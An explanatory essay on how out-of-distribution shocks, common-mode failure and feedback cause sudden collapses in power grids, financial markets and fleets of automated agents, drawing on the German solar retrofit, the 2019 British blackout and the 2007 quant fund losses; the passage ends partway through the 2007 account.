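# Out-of-distribution shocks and sudden failure in tightly coupled automated systems

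## What an out-of-distribution shock is, and why coupling matters

Electricity grids, financial markets and transport now depend on large numbers of agents, meaning automated devices or programs that sense conditions and act on them. Agents range from protection relays (switches that disconnect equipment when a reading passes a limit) to AI models. Groups of agents can run well for years and then fail together within seconds or hours. This can begin with an out-of-distribution shock, a change that puts one or more agents outside the conditions their makers prepared them for.

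German solar plants nearly provided a very large example. The European grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, which rises when there is too much power and falls when there is too little. Until 2011, solar plants in Germany were set to shut off at 50.2 Hz. That is a reasonable response to a surplus for a single plant, but all the plants had the same setting. On a sunny day, about 9 gigawatts would have shut off at once, while the reserves of the whole European grid could cover only 3 gigawatts, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, the German economics ministry's (BMWi) summary of a study by the consulting firm Ecofys. A slight surplus would have become a severe shortage. The rule dated from 2005 and 2006, when solar power was negligible, as Döring, of Ecofys, explains. In 2012 the government ordered new settings for plants already in service. The work ran late because so many network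 operators, owners, installers and manufacturers were involved, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014).

### The operating range

An agent's operating range is the set of conditions its makers trained it on, calibrated it on or designed it for. A learned system's range comes from its training data. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label a picture of an airplane as one or the other. A statistical model's range comes from its calibration sample, the past records its builders fit it to. Trading firms backtest a strategy by running it on old market data before they risk money on it. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022), which draws on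 189 interviews with people in the markets, found this to be standard procedure. If a strategy's builders tuned it on five calm years, its range is the conditions of those years. For a system with fixed rules, the range is a design limit, like the 50.2 Hz in the solar switch.

*Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025), a set of slides on automation failures, revisits the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot check whether its model of the world fits the world around it, so it can do the right thing for a world it is not in. The same term covers the neural network classifier and the solar switch because both have this limitation. The switch's rule made sense only in a country with hardly any solar power, but nobody had written that condition into its settings. An operating range can therefore include assumptions about other agents, such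 as how many there are.

The analogy is imperfect. An engineer can read a relay's limits from its settings, but nobody can do that with a large AI model. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers train such models in several stages on different data, some of which outsiders cannot inspect, so an input may be familiar from one stage and new to another. To get inputs that were certainly new to a language model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to train a small one from scratch on simple stories with essentially no typing errors, then add such errors to its inputs. Researchers also disagree about what "out-of-distribution" means. Some reserve the term for entirely new classes of object, while others include changes of style or context, according to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025). Farquhar and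 Gal's *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* separates four meanings.

A relay outside its range usually responds in a way known in advance, by disconnecting. A learned model outside its range may keep producing answers that are wrong and overconfident, a danger that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still attributes to today's largest models. With relays, the surprise tends to come from the combined effect of many predictable responses, but a learned model's individual responses can also be unexpected.

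### Complexity and coupling

Whether a problem in one agent spreads to others depends on how they are connected. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He classified systems along two dimensions.

One dimension is how the parts interact. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, the consequences of a breakdown are easy to follow. In a complex system, the parts share connections and feed back on each other, and operators see their state indirectly, so small failures can combine in ways that designers didn't plan and operators don't understand at the time. The other dimension is coupling. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled process as one that allows no delay, has a fixed order and only one way to reach its goal, and has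 no spare parts or buffers beyond those its designers put in. The lack of delay matters most among automated agents, where tight coupling means a link so fast and direct that one part's response reaches the others before anyone can intervene.

The two dimensions do different work. Complexity produces the unexpected combination of failures, and tight coupling lets it spread, as Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, puts the theory in brief. (Perrow also held that systems with both properties will inevitably have such accidents, which other researchers dispute.)

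A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in many unplanned ways, but if a teacher is ill, someone else takes the class, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision.

A power grid is tightly coupled. A disturbance in Atlanta could show up in frequency measurements in Albany, New York, well over a thousand kilometers away, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). Interchangeable generation loosens the coupling somewhat, since hydropower can replace coal when demand is low. It is harder to say whether the grid's interactions are linear or complex. The physics is well understood, which suggests a linear system, but *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues, 2008) describes links between failures that stay hidden until some event exposes them. The best-known example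 is a relay with a defect that shows only when there is a fault nearby. These hidden links put the grid toward the complex end, at least under stress.

The first edition of *Normal Accidents* did not cover finance, but Min and Borch place automated stock markets high on both of its dimensions, interactive complexity and tight coupling, and the case is strong. The United States has thirteen national stock exchanges and more than 40 other trading venues, and the same share may trade on many of them. Programs watch the orders on each venue, and the fastest respond within millionths or billionths of a second. People are far slower. Min and Borch report that at one unusually careful London firm, staff took almost 30 minutes to shut down trading after losing the fast connection they used to monitor it.

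### Common-mode failure and cascade

Many agents can fail at about the same time for two different reasons, and the remedies differ.

In a common-mode failure, several parts fail from one shared cause, such as the same design, data or setting. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines what nuclear engineers call common cause failure in much the same way. The parts don't need to have any contact with each other. For example, two identical relays on separate continents can fail on the same reading. The criteria used by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also cover components that had not failed but had deficiencies that would have made them fail if they had been needed. A population of agents built on the same or very similar models, data or settings is a monoculture, and all of its agents are exposed to common-mode failure.

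A cascade is a sequence in which each failure or disconnection makes the next more likely. The parts must be connected, but they don't need to be similar. Baldick and colleagues define a cascade in power grids as a series of dependent failures that successively weakens the system. They note that the link from one failure to the next can be a protection device that reacted correctly.

The British power cut of 9 August 2019 had both. Bialek (2019) sets out the steps:

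1. At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line. The line disconnected after 0.1 seconds and reconnected after 20, which is routine.
2. The strike shifted the timing of the alternating current, and small generators with a protection setting sensitive to such shifts disconnected. That took away 150 megawatts, about as much as engineers expected.
3. The Hornsea offshore wind farm fell from 799 MW to 62 MW because its turbines had incorrect control settings.
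4. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant stopped over a discrepancy in its speed readings, and another 244 MW went.
5. With 1,131 MW gone, the frequency fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second. This was the threshold of a second protection setting on small generators, and 350 MW more disconnected.

The grid operator, ESO, had enough automatic backup to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, the size of the largest single source at the time. The frequency kept falling until an automatic safeguard cut off 1.1 million customers, as UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* recounts.

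Steps 2 and 5 were common-mode failures, since in each many small generators with the same kind of setting reacted to the same reading. Step 4 led to step 5 through a cascade, in which the earlier losses made the frequency fall rapidly and that fall set off the later losses. Hornsea and Little Barford fit neither description neatly, because lightning exposed two unrelated faults within moments of each other. The figures for the small generators are only estimates. According to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*, the companies that run the local networks had no detailed monitoring of these generators.

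### Why a safe fallback can be dangerous

A fallback is what an agent does when its readings or checks indicate abnormal conditions. It may stop, disconnect, sell or ask a person. Small generators, for example, disconnect at abnormal frequencies because a local network disconnected from the main grid could otherwise stay live and endanger people. But ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, warns in *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014) that using a single disconnection threshold for a large number of units can endanger the whole interconnected system.

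A fallback shifts the agent's load to the rest of the system, which is safe as long as the rest of the system can handle it. Europe's 3 GW reserve could have covered the loss of 300,000 solar plants of 10 kilowatts each, but not three times that number. A designer working on one inverter had no reason to calculate the combined loss.

The German solar switches pushed in the right direction, but much too hard. Other fallbacks create positive feedback, a loop in which a response enlarges the disturbance that caused it. According to BMWi, German wind farms, biomass plants and other small generators with a capacity of 27 GW would have shut off when the frequency *fell* to 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power. The equivalent in markets is the stop-loss order, which automatically sells a holding once losses pass a set level. One firm's sale lowers the price, which triggers the next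 firm's order. The orders stay hidden until they are triggered, so no firm can count them beforehand. Forced liquidation, the automatic closing of a borrowed position once its collateral falls below a set level, can work the same way.

Some fallbacks cause harm because they are hard to undo. On 9 August, two types of train in south-east England shut down their power converters when the grid frequency fell to 49.0 Hz, and some of the trains stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop. UKERC notes that the stranded trains blocked key routes for hours.

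Agents still need fallbacks. Ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance, delays the need for them. Varying when and how agents fall back also helps. After the retrofit, Germany's older solar plants above 10 kilowatts still shut off at high frequency, but at different frequencies, and newer ones reduce their output gradually, as pv Europe's *Fact check* explains.

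### A test for calling a shock out-of-distribution

One objection is that after any disaster, an investigator can find something unusual about the day and call it out-of-distribution without explaining the failure.

Some definitions in machine learning do make "out-of-distribution" circular as an explanation of failure. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) discusses one under which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) also ties the term to a model's performance. This is practical for an engineer who has to decide when to trust a landing camera, but it can't explain why the model failed, because the failure is the reason the images are called out-of-distribution.

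A claim that a shock was out-of-distribution can be tested if it states three things: the variable, its earlier recorded or designed range, and the value it reached. The range has to come from records or documents older than the event. On 9 August 2019, the grid's reserve was designed to cover a sudden loss of generation of up to 1,000 MW, and the loss reached 1,131 MW before the last small generators disconnected. The loss was therefore outside the designed range. The lightning strike was not out-of-distribution by this test, because by Bialek's account the voltage disturbance stayed within the limits that generators are supposed to ride through. The German case shows that the test can also be applied before a blackout, since engineers identified the frequency, the reserve and the likely loss in advance.

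The out-of-range test lets an investigator choose the variable, and on most days some variable sets a record. Perrow describes how investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, while no one looks at the plants that had A and B but no accident. The variable should therefore be one that the agents measured or that the designers sized the system for, and investigators should also check whether it left its range on quiet days. Even then, the test establishes only that conditions were outside the range. Showing that they caused the failure takes a separate, step-by-step argument. Outsiders mostly cannot see the training data of large AI models, so they often have to test against a stand-in for the real range.

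Naming a limit in advance is also much easier than foreseeing the route to it. Baldick and colleagues note that checking every sequence of *k* failures among *n* components means examining about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> cases, which is a trillion for three failures among 10,000 components. Critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a point of instability, is a proposed warning sign that does not require knowing the route.

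An out-of-distribution shock can start with an unusual trigger or an ordinary one. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut two transatlantic cables that their operator had laid far apart so that no single accident would break both. The London trading firm that relied on them stopped trading, and the disruption spread no further. On 9 August the trigger was an ordinary lightning strike, and the automated responses to it created the unusual conditions. A planner who prepares only for extreme events will miss shocks that start this way.

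Four questions bring out the same facts in any such event, and for 9 August the answers are short.

- **Which quantity left which range?** The sudden loss of generation passed the 1,000 MW for which the operator held backup.
- **What did the agents have in common?** Large numbers of small generators had the same types of protection with the same thresholds.
- **How did one agent's response change conditions for the others?** Each disconnection took power off the grid and made the frequency fall faster, until the fall itself set off more disconnections.
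- **What stopped the failure?** The automatic disconnection of 1.1 million customers brought demand down toward the generation that was left.

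## Why a system can absorb small shocks and collapse under a large one

In the British power cut of 9 August 2019, the loss of generation exceeded what the backup could cover by only 13%. Many systems similarly cope with every disturbance up to some size and fail badly beyond it. Four simple models help explain why. They involve a cause that many agents share, losses that pass between agents, responses that reinforce themselves, and designs tuned too closely to expected conditions. None of them describes a real system in detail, and researchers still argue about how much some of them explain.

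### A shared cause

If 100 agents each fail on 1% of days, independently of the others, an average of one fails per day. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is the sum of C(100, *j*) × 0.01<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.99<sup>100−*j*</sup> over every *j* from 10 to 100, or about 1 in 13 million.

Now add a rare state of the world. It has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on any given day, and while it lasts each agent fails with probability 0.9. It could be a market condition outside the operating range of a model they all use. If *q* is the probability of the rare state, *a* the ordinary failure rate and *b* the failure rate in the rare state, the average failure rate is

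(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb* = 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0109.

So the average failure rate has gone from 1% to about 1.09%, which hardly anyone would notice in a failure log. But the chance of ten or more simultaneous failures is now about 1 in 1,000, some 13,000 times as high as before, because the rare state almost always produces at least that many (usually around 90).

Redundancy also loses most of its value. If three agents guarding against the same hazard fail independently, all three fail on the same day about once in a million days. With the rare state included, this happens about once in 1,370 days, and adding a fourth agent only lengthens the interval to about 1,520 days.

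In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a more general version of this result for a fleet of AI agents that all run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that serves as the base for many products. They show that the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that stays the same however many agents join the fleet. They also argue that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot lower this floor, and that only prevention or less shared dependence can. This second claim depends on further assumptions, including that the harm is irreversible and that no review can intercept the action. Many failures don't fit these assumptions. For example, a stalled vehicle that blocks a road can be moved.

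A 500-day test has about a 61% chance (0.999<sup>500</sup>) of missing the rare state altogether. In that case the recorded failures are independent, so even a careful statistician will find no correlations between agents.

The model is worth little as a forecast because its results depend on the values chosen for *q* and *b*. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative and describe calibration as the central open problem. The overall pattern is less sensitive to those choices than the exact figures. If the rare state is ten times rarer, the chance of a mass failure is 1 in 10,000, still about 1,300 times the chance under independence.

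The value of *b* is more of a problem. Agents built on the same model may have different instructions and inputs, in which case a condition that defeats one may not affect most of the others. If *b* were 0.05 instead of 0.9, the rare state would add a mass failure only about once every 35,000 days. Researchers can study this experimentally, because they can measure how similar AI models' errors are.

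### Shared losses

So far the agents have had no contact with each other. Links give them another way to fail together, but links also protect them.

Suppose ten firms each have a buffer of 10, so a firm fails if it bears a loss of more than 10. They agree to split any loss equally. If one of them loses 80, each bears 8 and they all survive. If one loses 120, each bears 12 and they all fail. If the firms instead form two groups of five that share losses only within the group, each member of the affected group bears 16 when the loss is 80 and 24 when it is 120, so five firms fail in either case.

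| Loss at one firm | Failures if all ten share | Failures in two groups of five | Failures with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 120 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A sharing group's threshold is the sum of its firms' buffers, which is 100 for ten firms and 50 for five. The best arrangement depends on how often losses of each size occur. If 99 losses in 100 are of 80 and the other is of 120, an average of 0.1 firms fail per loss with full sharing, compared with one with no sharing and five with two groups. Full sharing has the lowest average and no failures in 99 of the 100 losses, but it is the only arrangement of the three in which a single loss can make all ten firms fail.

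Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a result of this kind for banks that lend to each other. In their basic model there are *n* banks of equal size. Each earns *a* in normal times and owes *v* to outside creditors, such as depositors, whom it has to pay first, so its buffer is *a* − *v*. Then one bank's earnings fall by ε. The critical size of the shock is

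ε\* = *n*(*a* − *v*),

which is again the sum of the buffers. Provided that the debts between banks are large enough, the most stable network for shocks below ε\* is one in which every bank owes equal amounts to all the others. The least stable is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to a single neighbor. Above ε\* the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring and every bank in it defaults. A network of clusters with only weak ties between them does better than either.

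The number of shocks matters as well as their size. If *p* banks suffer a shock at once, the critical size for each shock is *n*(*a* − *v*)/*p*. In the example with ten firms, two losses of 60 break all ten if they all share losses. Separate groups don't help if one loss lands in each group, since every firm still bears 12. Groups therefore protect much better against a local shock than against a shared cause that hits several groups at once.

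The toy example leaves out who bears the loss that the buffers can't absorb. When ten firms share a loss of 120, their buffers absorb 100, leaving 20. When the firms are split into two groups, the affected group's buffers absorb only 50, leaving 70. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, part of the loss falls on the stricken bank's outside creditors, such as depositors, which is why weakly linked clusters do better under large shocks. Because the clusters save banks partly at depositors' expense, a government that insures deposits might not consider them much of an improvement.

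This account makes other simplifications. In the paper, banks have no agreement to share losses, which spread because a bank that cannot pay its debts leaves its creditors short. When the shock is below ε\*, the fully linked network saves the other banks, but the bank that was hit still fails. The sharp threshold also depends partly on the assumption that a bank gets nothing by selling its long-term investments early. If it can sell them piece by piece and recover some of their value, full linking still does better than the ring for an intermediate range of shocks, but may do worse than clusters.

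A more serious challenge is that the links may matter little. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, compared a network of banks with the same banks without any links between them. Under a wide range of assumptions about shocks, the links typically added only modest losses. One of their examples shows why. A central bank has a net worth of 10 and owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four other banks, which have a net worth of 5 each. It loses 80. Its net worth covers 10 of that and the outside creditors lose 50. The remaining 20, a quarter of the loss, falls on the four banks, which lose 5 each and can just survive.

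Acemoglu and colleagues reply in a footnote that this model has no outside creditors with a prior claim, which in effect caps the size of the shock and so limits contagion. The technical point is fair, but it doesn't establish how often such large shocks occur. Glasserman and Young still accept that contagion can matter, but they think severe cases need more than unpaid debts, such as forced sales that depress prices or a loss of confidence. They cite an estimate from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty risk in the 2007–2009 crisis came from falling market values and a third from actual defaults.

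The insurer AIG, for example, had sold banks guarantees on pools of assets, including risky mortgages. According to *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2015), losses in most of those pools never got large enough for the guarantees to pay out. But as the assets deteriorated, the guarantees became more valuable, the banks demanded collateral to match, and those demands brought AIG down. The survey also notes that models with identical banks hide the effects of differences in size and debt.

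This evidence suggests that simple domino effects explain financial crises less well than feedback through prices does. The sharing model may fit a power grid better, since a grid's reserves cover failures at any connected plant, up to a fixed total.

### Positive feedback

Suppose that a shock of size *s* provokes a response that adds *gs* to the disturbance. That addition provokes a further response of *g*²*s*, and so on. As long as *g* is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

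total effect = *s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.5, a shock that would lower a price by 1% lowers it by 2%. With *g* at 0.9, the price falls by 10%. A small rise in *g* does far more harm when *g* is already high. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total fall by about a tenth, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. When *g* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because each round is at least as large as the one before. The rounds continue until something outside the loop stops them, such as sellers running out of things to sell or an exchange halting trading.

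A high *g* also makes the disturbance last for more rounds. With *g* at 0.5, over 90% of the total effect occurs within four rounds, but with *g* at 0.9 it takes 22. (This slower fading is the idea behind critical slowing down.) If a round takes a minute, people have about 22 minutes to step in, but among programs that respond within a millisecond, those 22 rounds take at most 22 milliseconds.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) gives the best-known account of where *g* comes from in markets. Market liquidity is how easily people can trade something without moving its price. The traders who provide it often borrow to do so, and they have to put up part of the price themselves, which is called the margin. When these traders take a loss and have no spare capital, they must sell. Their sales push the price down, so they lose money on whatever they still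 hold, and their lenders may demand a higher margin. They then have to sell more.

In the model, the effect on the price of one dollar of losses is

1/(*k* − *l*) = 1/*k* + *l*/*k*² + *l*²/*k*³ + …,

with one term for each trip around the loop. Here 1/*k* is the direct fall in the price for each dollar lost, and *l* is the extra money that traders need for each dollar that the price falls. The feedback *g* is therefore *l*/*k*.

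In a hypothetical market, each $1 million of losses directly lowers the price by 1 cent, and each 1-cent fall leaves traders short of another $0.5 million. Then *g* is 0.5, and an initial $1 million loss lowers the price by 2 cents in total. Now suppose some buyers leave, so that each $1 million of losses directly lowers the price by 1.8 cents. The traders hold the same positions, but *g* is now 0.9 and the same initial loss lowers the price by 18 cents. The total fall is nine times as large, although the direct effect of each loss has less than doubled.

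One reason *g* rises as liquidity falls is that each sale moves the price further. Another is that *l* can rise as well. Lenders often set margins according to how much the price has been moving. If they cannot tell a fall caused by bad news from one caused by a lack of buyers, they treat both as a sign of risk and ask for more margin. But a trader with a higher margin has borrowed less, so each dollar of losses forces a smaller sale.

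In the model, a small shock may also leave the price unchanged. As long as the traders have spare capital, a loss forces nobody to sell, and the price stays at the asset's fundamental value. The feedback appears only when the spare capital runs out. In one numerical example, the fundamental value is 120, the traders have 900 in cash, and there are two stable prices, 120 and about 94. If the traders lose 150, the stable price at 120 disappears and the market can only settle in a highly illiquid state. In *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes that many cloud systems similarly have one stable state in normal operation and another when "overloaded", because a system that is short of capacity may lack the capacity to add more.

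The crash of October 1987 fits the pattern. Margins on futures contracts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from $5,000 to $15,000 per contract. By the end of 19 October, thirteen of the firms responsible for keeping trade going on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left, according to a report by the American market regulator, quoted by Brunnermeier and Pedersen. But this is a single episode with several possible causes. The usual explanation is portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells automatically as prices fall, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen present their spiral as an addition to it.

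The main objection comes from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's own theory, in which margins can also stabilize a market. If lenders know that a price is low only because buyers are temporarily scarce, they should expect it to recover, which makes the loan safer and justifies a lower margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen respond that margins on S&P 500 futures rose in the liquidity crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007, and that anecdotes from the brokers who lend to hedge funds suggest the same pattern. This evidence is decent for futures but thinner for other markets.

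A second objection is that *g* changes during the event, and an estimate from quiet months may be close to zero because traders had capital to spare. The formula is best read as a description of one moment. A risk manager can use it to decide what to watch, chiefly the depth of the market and the amount of borrowing, but nobody can compute the next crash from a single value of *g*.

### Designs tuned to expected disturbances

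The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed that some systems are fragile because someone designed them well, an idea they call highly optimized tolerance. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a forester who plants trees on a square grid. Occasionally a spark lands, and the fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forester knows where sparks are likely and wants to keep as many trees as possible on average. The best plan is a dense forest with firebreaks that are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare.

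A later summary of the theory, in *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018), gives a general formula. Let *p* be the probability of a disturbance at some place and *S* the protection there, and let the damage be proportional to 1/*S*<sup>γ</sup>. With a fixed budget for protection, the expected damage is smallest when

*S* is proportional to *p*<sup>1/(γ+1)</sup>.

When γ equals 1, protection should be proportional to the square root of the risk. For example, a forester can build 110 km of firebreak in a forest where sparks are 100 times as common in the west as in the east, and a fire burns 1,000 hectares divided by the kilometers of firebreak on its side. The forester should build 100 km in the west and 10 km in the east, so a western fire burns 10 hectares and an eastern one burns 100.

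| Firebreaks, west and east | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, sparks reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km and 10 km (optimal) | 11 hectares | 99 hectares |
| 80 km and 30 km | 13 hectares | 33 hectares |
| 55 km and 55 km | 18 hectares | 18 hectares |

The optimal plan beats an even split by about 40% as long as the sparks fall where the forester expects, but it does more than five times as badly as the even split if the pattern reverses. The 50.2 Hz setting on German solar plants had the same weakness.

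In the grid model, Carlson and Doyle found that a forest laid out for one pattern of sparks is fragile in two ways. If sparks fall evenly instead, larger fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire cross it. Neither change has much effect on a randomly planted forest, although such a forest yields far less timber at high density.

*Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later statement of the theory, argues that being robust yet fragile is an inevitable part of complexity, not an accident of design or evolution. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) instead attribute the danger to the forester's choice to maximize average yield, which allows occasional ruinous fires even if the sparks fall exactly as expected. They solved the problem again for a forester for whom a loss twice as large is more than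 twice as bad. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 for a fairly cautious forester and to 0.888 for a more cautious one, and fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared.

That is a very small sacrifice for the protection, but Newman and colleagues note that it could be larger in other models. They also only conjecture that the cautious design performs better when the sparks change. The 80 km and 30 km plan above gives the conjecture some slight support, since its average is slightly worse but it cuts the damage after a reversal by two thirds. Carlson and Doyle themselves suggest designing for less than the peak yield, as engineers commonly do, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. Any tuned design seems to have some fragility to unexpected shocks, but extreme fragility comes from tuning for the last few percent of yield.

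Critics have also attacked the theory's statistics. It predicts that the sizes of failures follow a power law, in which the frequency of events falls by a fixed factor every time their size doubles. Newman and colleagues calculate that, under the theory, fires at least 100 times as large should be 1,000 times as rare. In data on real forest fires, they are only about ten times as rare. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle have to assume other power laws to derive theirs. These are good reasons to doubt the theory's account of how often disasters of each size happen. They do little to weaken the point about fragility, which does not need a power law, and Carlson and Doyle call power laws the least consequential feature of such systems.

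One could still object that the theory can explain any failure after the fact, since a designer can always say that nobody expected the cause. Carlson and Doyle suggest a check that does not depend on hindsight, which involves rearranging the system slightly, or replacing a carefully chosen part with a more random one, and seeing whether the system's behavior changes radically. They also say that their forest model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

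### Why a record of stability is weak evidence

If someone thinks it is even odds whether the 1-in-1,000 state exists for a group of agents, 500 quiet days should lower their estimate from 50% to 0.61/(0.61 + 1), or 38%, by Bayes' rule. A tester would need about 3,000 days, more than eight years, to have a 95% chance of seeing the state at least once. Few groups of automated agents stay the same for that long. The software changes and the number of agents grows, so the early part of the record describes a different system.

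Long records also contain much more evidence about small failures than about large ones. Brooker points out that single machines in a large cloud system fail all the time, so the code that handles those failures runs constantly. Failures of many machines at once are rare, and the response to them has usually not been tested at the system's current scale. During one, central controllers may suddenly receive thousands of times their usual traffic.

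Surviving one large shock doesn't prove that a system would survive another of the same size. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) simulated 1,000 banks that each had 20% of their assets in loans to other banks and a buffer equal to 4% of their assets. A bank that lends evenly to five or more others loses at most 4% when one of them fails, so it takes at least two failures to bring it down. Each run wiped out all of one random bank's assets except its loans to other banks, and measured how far the failures spread. In networks with an average of more than eight links per bank, failures spread widely in at most 5 of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed in each of those runs.

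The banks all started with the same balance sheet, and the initial shock was of the same kind every time. Only the pattern of links and the place where the shock landed differed between runs. Someone who had watched a few hundred of the harmless runs would have had good reason to call the system safe. In a paper dated March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers failed, Gai and Kapadia warned that past resilience to large shocks was unlikely to be a reliable guide to the future.

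A long run without failures can also lead operators to weaken a system. Brooker observes that spare capacity for failures goes unused for years, so it is tempting to cut. An operator who cuts it because nothing has gone wrong is relying on a record from when the system had a larger buffer. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, the risk of contagion can rise extremely quickly once buffers have worn down to a critical level.

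Records are still useful. They are good evidence about frequent failures, and 500 days without a mass failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a daily probability above about 1 in 170. They are far more informative if they also show how close the system came to its limits. For the ten firms with a threshold of 100, a largest shared loss of 95 would be a warning and a largest loss of 20 some comfort, although neither log would contain a failure. Operators can also create the rare state on purpose by feeding the agents abnormal inputs or disconnecting several of them at once. Such a test can reveal in an afternoon a failure that might otherwise take eight years to appear, provided that someone has thought of the right state to test.

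## The losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds with long records of steady profit lost a large part of their value within days. Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. The worst hit were quantitative funds, which used statistical models to choose their trades. The bad news that summer was about American mortgages, but these funds mainly traded ordinary shares, and the stock market rose on the first two days of heavy losses. Press reports said that some of the best-known funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

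Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so no outsider has a full record of what happened. In the most detailed reconstruction, two MIT researchers simulated simple versions of the funds' strategies on real share prices. They used daily prices in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) and records of about 805 million individual trades in a sequel with the same title (Khandani and Lo, 2008).

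### How a market-neutral fund makes and loses money

Most of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they tried to profit whether the market rose or fell. Such a fund uses a model fitted to past prices to rank stocks by how well they are likely to do. It buys the highest-ranked stocks and sells short the lowest-ranked. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them, which makes a profit if the price falls. Because the fund puts equal amounts on both sides, a general rise in the market brings a gain on one side and a similar loss on the other. The fund earns only the difference between the returns of the two groups.

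That difference is small, so funds borrow to enlarge it. With $25 million of its own capital, a fund might own $100 million of stocks and be short another $100 million. The two positions add up to $200 million, or eight times the capital, so the fund's leverage is 8:1. If the stocks it owns fall by 3% and the stocks it has shorted rise by 3%, the fund loses $3 million on each side, for a total of $6 million, or 24% of its capital.

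The fund then has $19 million of capital but still holds $200 million of positions, so its leverage has risen above 10:1. To get back to 8:1, it has to sell $21 million of the stocks it owns and buy back $27 million of the stocks it shorted. A $6 million loss has led to $48 million of trades, each of which pushes prices against any other fund with the same positions. The feedback is the same kind as in the formula *s*/(1 − *g*), except that purchases do as much harm as sales.

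Falling returns gave funds a reason to borrow so much. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated earned an average of 0.57% a day before trading costs in 1998, but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money competed for the same profits. To match the return it earned at 2:1 leverage in 1998, a fund would have needed almost 9:1 by 2007. According to the sequel, leverage ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 were common among such funds.

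### The week of 6 August

The simulated strategy is very simple. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better. The amount in each stock is

−(1/*N*) × (the stock's return yesterday − the average return yesterday),

where *N* is the number of stocks. It makes money if yesterday's moves partly reverse, which they often do, because a large sale tends to push a price too low for a short time. It loses money if the moves continue. Khandani and Lo ran it on about 3,700 American stocks. In the table, "unleveraged" means one dollar of stocks on each side for every dollar of capital, so 8:1 leverage multiplies the returns by four.

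| August 2007 | Strategy, unleveraged | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Daily figures show little sign of trouble on Monday, 6 August, but trade records show heavy pressure from the opening until about 1 p.m. on the stocks that quantitative models rank highest and lowest. Khandani and Lo also found a shorter period of pressure on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and signs that someone had been reducing portfolios of these stocks since July.

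**Tuesday** brought the first loss in the daily simulation.

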